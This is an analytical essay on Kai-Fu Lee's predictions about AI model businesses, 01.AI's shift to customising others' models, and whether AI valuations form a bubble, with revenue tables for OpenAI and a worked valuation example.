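OpenAI's revenue growth shows that free models have not eliminated demand for paid ones. Its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and about 2.6 times the figure for a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That is well over twice the revenue CNBC had reported for all of 2024. The growth is within the range that Lee had said could justify the spending.

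The table gives the revenue and loss figures that the Wall Street Journal took from investor documents, as relayed by 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Costs are calculated as revenue plus loss.

| OpenAI, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
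| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of third-quarter share-based pay, and would be $13.5 billion with it included. Costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, but revenue grew faster in percentage terms, by about 49% compared with 24% for costs. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even in roughly a year.

They may not continue. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September and, according to the Wall Street Journal, still about that in late November. At that rate, quarterly revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Costs have been growing almost as fast.

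Outsiders cannot fully test Lee's claim that most of this money buys future revenue, because the published figures do not separate the cost of training new models from the cost of serving current customers. A company that loses money because it is training its next model can become profitable by stopping the training, at least until a rival's model overtakes its own, but that would not make a company profitable if it also loses money on each answer.

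Cheap competition has probably had some effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery in OpenAI's growth partly to "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI has also begun to use its audience as Lee expected a winner to do. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), it started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to earn $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of its revenue.

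Anthropic also shows that models can be sold. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, although it counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Together the two companies sold more than $25 billion of AI in three months. Lee was right that selling models would be a brutal business for most companies, but he badly underestimated how much the leaders could sell.

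### Three survivors?

In the March 2025 interview, Lee guessed that China would end up with three model makers: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) adds his guess for the United States: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He said China might also have a fourth.

So far it has at least six. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, were preparing to list by July 2026. Lee set no date, and a company can list its shares and still fail, so the forecast could yet come true. To support it, he said in the interview that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", meaning foundation models, but investors have since valued Moonshot at about 330 billion yuan ($46 billion), according to *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (Ermao 二毛, 2026). Lee himself called Moonshot's Kimi K3 model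 "excellent" in July 2026 and said 01.AI would use it, according to a profile on ceointerviews.ai.

One likely reason for the mistake is that the training ladder describes the cost of being first. A company willing to be six months behind can copy published methods and avoid expensive dead ends. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) cites an estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K2 cost $4.6 million to train. Like DeepSeek's figure, this surely leaves out some costs, but it is far below $1 billion. Lee had reason to know from training Yi-Lightning that a company could spend much less by following others.

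Lee's forecast that open source would win also has a mixed record. Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, including in America. But Alibaba did not release the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November 2026, Bloomberg reported. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, two months before Lee made his forecast. So Alibaba, one of the three companies he expected to survive, was already giving away good models and charging for its best one. That looks like a sensible way to make money from models, and it suggests that openness is partly a strategy for companies that are behind.

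### What Lee did with his own company

Lee's decisions at 01.AI are better evidence of his beliefs than his interviews, because he had money and staff at stake. In October 2024 he said the company would "never abandon pre-training", TMTPost reported. Eleven weeks later, on 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff were moving to Alibaba. DeepSeek's R1 cannot have caused the retreat, because it was released on 20 January, although DeepSeek's V3 had appeared in December. Lee later told Song that it was a business judgement, based on how much money it would take to come first and how likely 01.AI was to succeed.

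The company then moved steadily away from its own models. In March 2025 it launched a platform for using DeepSeek inside companies. It stopped offering its public model service in September 2026, and now customises DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM for business customers, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). Lee sells company-wide projects to chief executives, following the example of Palantir, the American company that combines a customer's data and builds decision-making software on top of it. He does not want to sell single agents for a few hundred thousand yuan, because an agent that replaces ten customer-service workers leaves the business mostly unchanged.

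01.AI's orders have grown quickly. In an internal speech that Song published in May 2026, Lee set a target of 1.5 to 2 billion yuan of contracts for the year. Song reported that the company had already passed 1.5 billion, up from about 0.5 billion in 2025. But orders are commitments to buy, and audited revenue in 2025 was only 0.25 billion yuan, or about $35 million. Lee had projected 0.1 billion for the first quarter of that year. If the company met that projection, its revenue averaged half as much in each of the other three quarters.

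The company is not yet profitable either. Lee told staff that it would break even in some quarter of 2027, becoming the first Chinese "AI 2.0" company to do so. He also plans a Hong Kong listing that year, for which 01.AI must restructure its offshore holding company (Chang, 2026, *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*).

Ermao objects that customers buy from 01.AI because of Lee. On this view, Lee gets access to the chief executive, and his engineers then build a custom product that 01.AI cannot easily sell again, which was the problem with AI 1.0. Lee's figures give this some support. He said he had met more than a hundred chief executives one to one in a year and closed 10–15% of deals, which would be perhaps 10 to 15 customers. Lee replies that 01.AI works as a partner and earns recurring revenue with high margins, but he has not published the renewal rates that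 would settle the question.

His new business also gives him a commercial interest in this debate. 01.AI pays nothing for the weights of the models it builds on, so each good free model improves its product, and customers are easier to win if they believe that models are interchangeable. Lee declared foundation models a commodity only after he had largely stopped making them. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to trust the financial accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic over his view of the two companies. His recent remarks about American profits deserve some extra weight because they don't help him sell DeepSeek.

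Lee says even his own market is not fully ready. Song lists four conditions that Lee thinks a boom in Chinese business software requires. Chief executives must take charge of AI themselves, companies must pay for results instead of choosing the lowest bid, AI must produce larger gains that customers can measure, and deploying it must become much cheaper. Not all of these conditions had been met by June 2026. In December, Lee complained that many large companies could not get even a 5% rise in profit from AI. About half of 01.AI's revenue now comes from outside China, where he says it is easier to sell.

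## Does he think AI is in a bubble?

Lee gave his most direct answer on 8 November 2026, days after the Nasdaq index fell more than 5% in one session. He told 21st Century Business Herald that he did not think AI was a bubble, but that the leading companies' share prices could still halve.

The two remarks are compatible because "bubble" can mean that the technology is worthless, that it is valuable but prices have outpaced real growth, or that particular companies are overpriced, regardless of the industry as a whole. Lee has consistently denied that AI is worthless. He has long said that some AI companies are overpriced, and since November 2025 he has also said that prices have outpaced growth.

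### From a shakeout to the last song

In late 2023, Lee told The Information that China's generative-AI start-ups were in a "qualifying round". Large internet companies and dozens of start-ups were building language models, in what local media called a "war of 100 models". He expected the start-ups to prove first that they could build a good model. Those that passed would then have to increase their revenue and eventually make a profit. He was forecasting that many companies would fail, which implies that investors had overpaid for some of them. That does not settle whether AI as a whole was overvalued.

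He was blunter in March 2024, when he told a conference in Hong Kong that a "reckoning" was coming for unprofitable AI companies. According to *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024), he complained that many model companies were run by researchers "who care only about making a great model", and said this "science fair phase" had to end. He said investors would soon ask about revenue, growth and when the company would break even. Lee thought Google had lost its lead to OpenAI by indulging too many competing research plans. He preferred the example of Huawei, which took one academic discovery, a signal-encoding method called the polar code, and concentrated on selling it in 5G equipment.

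Nine months later, the reckoning affected Lee's own company, 01.AI, which moved most of its pre-training staff to Alibaba. Investors have been more patient with the largest companies, including OpenAI, which still loses a lot of money.

In the November 2025 Bloomberg interview, Lee accepted the word "bubble" for the current AI boom, but in a limited sense. "The bubble is merely that it's gotten ahead of itself," he said of American AI. He said there was substance "under the foam", but did not claim that OpenAI was worth its price.

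He also said that makers of humanoid robots were overpriced and that it was "much more prudent to invest in small devices". His example was Plaud, whose device listens to meetings, summarises them and reminds the user what to do. Chinese companies can build such products cheaply and improve them quickly, and Lee expects glasses, watches, wristbands or necklaces to suit an always-listening assistant better than a phone does. The advice is plausible, since testing demand for a wristband costs much less than developing a humanoid robot. But competitors can also copy such devices cheaply, and Lee gave no valuations for either group, so it is hard to tell how much cheaper the device makers were as investments.

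The June article *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) names two executives, Chi Zhang of Alibaba Cloud and Lixue Xia of the computing company Infinigence AI. There is no evidence that Lee was among the speakers, so the article does not show that he gave another warning.

In a People's Daily article that August, Lee cited high valuations as signs that the AI revolution was moving quickly. His examples were the memory-chip maker ChangXin's market value of over 3 trillion yuan (about $420 billion) and the valuations of three model companies. Four weeks later, in an interview with Securities Times, he conceded that AI investment was overheated "to a certain degree". If so, the valuations were weaker evidence of progress than he had suggested.

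Lee told Securities Times that high valuations were not irrational, because investors had never seen a technology improve so quickly and some companies' revenue was growing 10-, 20- or 30-fold. He said their optimism might or might not last. Every party has a last song, he said, and people will ask whether the valuations make sense when the music stops, meaning when a company's growth slows from tenfold a year to threefold, and then to 1.2-fold.

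### How slower growth cuts a valuation

An invented example shows why this matters. A company has yearly revenue of 1, and investors value it at 50, so its revenue multiple (valuation divided by yearly revenue) is 50. The table shows three ways the next year could go. The last column assumes that investors will by then value the company at 10 times its revenue.

| Growth over the year | New revenue | Multiple if the valuation stays at 50 | Valuation at 10 times revenue |
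|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Threefold | 3 | about 17 | 30 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.2 | about 42 | 12 |

If revenue grows tenfold, an investor who paid the original price doubles their money. If it grows threefold, which would be excellent for most businesses, the investor loses 40%. If it grows by 20%, the valuation falls by 76%.

The multiple falls because investors were paying for future revenue. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year will have 100 times its present revenue in two years, while one that grows 1.2-fold a year will have 1.44 times. When investors see growth slow, they cut their forecasts for every later year. They would probably pay less than 10 times revenue for the slowest company in the table, which would make its fall larger.

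Lee also said a company must be able to explain how it makes a profit and how it gets customers to subscribe every year, because revenue is only a rough guide to what a company is worth. A company valued at five times its yearly revenue is valued at 25 times its yearly profit if it keeps 20% of revenue as profit, but at 100 times if it keeps 5%. For comparison, the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded at 19 times expected profits in mid-October 2026, slightly below its ten-year average, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*.

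Customer retention affects how hard it is to keep growing. Suppose the same company wants to raise its revenue from 10 to 12. It needs new sales worth 3 if customers renew 90% of its business, but 7 if they renew only half. Two companies can therefore report the same revenue and growth while one has to sell far more to avoid shrinking.

This argument is better than Lee's later claim that there is "no comparison" between today's boom and the dot-com bubble of 2000. He pointed out in November that the grocery-delivery company Webvan and the pet-supplies shop Pets.com never had workable businesses, whereas Palantir is profitable, Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly and OpenAI has a popular product. But the dot-com crash also hit companies with real customers. Shares in Cisco, which sold networking equipment, lost around 70% in the year to July 2001, even though its revenue rose by about 18%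 over the year and sales only began falling towards the end of it. Cisco's figures are very close to the bottom row of the table, and they are a reason to take Lee's remark about halving more seriously than his reassurance about 2000.

### Zhu Xiaohu and Robin Li

The venture investor Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi, gave a similar answer in early September, around the time of Lee's interview. He told Tencent's 深网 that he saw no bubble in the industry as a whole, because any data centre a company could finish would easily find customers. He did think some companies were overpriced, and said he would identify them by comparing their valuations with their revenue and asking whether the revenue would last.

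Zhu is especially doubtful about companies that sell access to a model, because a rival with an equally good model at a tenth of the price could take all their customers overnight. He expects them to end up with gross margins of 10–20%, like a water or electricity company, instead of the 60–70% that the leaders hope to keep. He also said that revenue growth slowing, flattening or turning negative would signal the end of a bubble.

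Zhu agrees with Lee about humanoid robots. He said that nearly 200 Chinese companies make very similar machines and have few real orders, and he called a 400-billion-yuan valuation for the robot maker Unitree far too high. He admitted that he had sold his own robot investments too early, because the bubble grew larger than he expected.

Zhu was much more confident than Lee about hardware. He said AI hardware companies had high valuations but no bubble at all, because demand was growing faster than supply and would at least triple in 2027. But he also said AI coding, a market of perhaps $200–300 billion, could not support a trillion dollars a year of capital spending. Much of that spending goes to hardware, so if video and office work do not bring in the missing revenue, the chip makers' customers will have to cut their orders. Lee's view seems more careful. He called chip companies "safe"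 but expects their products to become more alike and their advantage to shrink.

Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, warned on 17 November that AI could face a bubble if businesses that adopt it fail to increase their profits, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026). He said that applications had spread less than expected despite heavy spending on infrastructure and rising token use. The warning was milder than his earlier prediction, reported in Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*, that only a handful of companies would survive.

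Lee shares Li's concern about customers. He told Securities Times that a company should ask which figure in its accounts AI has improved, and that a company with no answer is using AI wrongly. Lee sees this as a management failure that a better project can fix, while Li sees a risk to the whole industry if enough companies have the same problem. Li probably has the better early warning, because a customer that earns nothing from AI is likely to cancel, and the slowdown in sellers' growth that worries Lee and Zhu comes only after that.

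### Did the autumn fall prove him right?

AI shares fell sharply within weeks of Lee's September warning. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and IANS's *China's AI-led market boom sees sharp connection due to unrealistic valuations* (2026) reported a sharp correction in Chinese AI shares. Lee had said that shares could halve, though he was talking about companies such as Palantir. Chip shares would have to fall by another third to drop that far.

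Lee's warning was about why valuations would fall, which share prices alone cannot confirm, although the timing looks good for him. Shares can drop because companies are growing more slowly, or because investors will pay less for the same growth. 21st Century Business Herald attributed the November fall partly to changed policy expectations after the American elections, and partly to doubts about electricity, building permits, financing and future demand for data centres. According to 이 (2026), in *AI 거품 우려, 급기야 中 AI기업 CEO 입에서도 나왔다*, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then added to the worry. Of these causes, only the doubts about demand are close to Lee's argument.

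The stall in OpenAI's annualised revenue during October and November is the kind of slowdown Lee had in mind. But the Wall Street Journal reported it only in late November, weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, so it cannot explain that day's fall. A fairer test of his view would be whether valuations fell much further at companies whose growth slowed than at companies whose growth held up.

Falls of this size are also fairly common. In July, two months before Lee's warning, Shanghai's technology-heavy Star Market 50 index lost more than 10% in two weeks (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters*). A warning about AI shares that gives no date will therefore probably be followed by a fall before long.

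Lee used to be more specific. In January 2018, during the AI 1.0 boom, he told Caixin that China had no AI bubble (*China Has No Artificial-Intelligence Bubble, Ex-Head of Google China Says*, 2018). Days later at Davos, he said there were many bubbles in AI and that they might burst by the end of the year, according to Sinovation (创新工场). He explained there that he meant start-ups with unrealistic stories and the investors who believed them, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. That September, he said many AI start-ups had lost 20–30% of their value in three or four months and might lose as much again, according to *AI Startup Values Have Slid by 30% and Could Fall Further* (Liu, 2018). A second fall of that size would have made the total loss 36–51%. His Davos forecast therefore had a date and at least some support, although the figures for the fall were his own.

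His warnings since 2023 have been much harder to test. He has given no date for the last song. He did give a size for the fall, a halving, but said only that it could happen, so he would be right either way. Growth is a sensible measure, but he hasn't said how slow it must be or what multiple would be too high. John Higgins of Capital Economics made a claim that was easier to check when he told Fortune (2026) in March that there was an argument, based on valuations, that the AI share bubble had already burst. Lee could make his claim testable by naming a few companies and the revenue they would need within two years to justify their current prices.

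He also has money at stake. Sinovation, his venture firm, manages about $3 billion, according to Caixin's profile of him. A venture fund gains from low prices when it invests and from high prices when it sells, so its interest in prices changes. But Lee's remarks about particular sectors tend to suit his business interests. When he recommended small devices over humanoid robots, he mentioned that Sinovation was betting on hardware. He now says that the biggest problem for China's 11 open-source model companies is making a profit, while his own AI company builds on their free models and plans to list its shares.

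His argument about growth is unfavorable to 01.AI, however. He told 21st Century Business Herald that 01.AI's business would grow about threefold in 2026 and twofold in 2027, when it plans to list. By his reasoning, investors should then be asking about its profits and how many of its customers renew.
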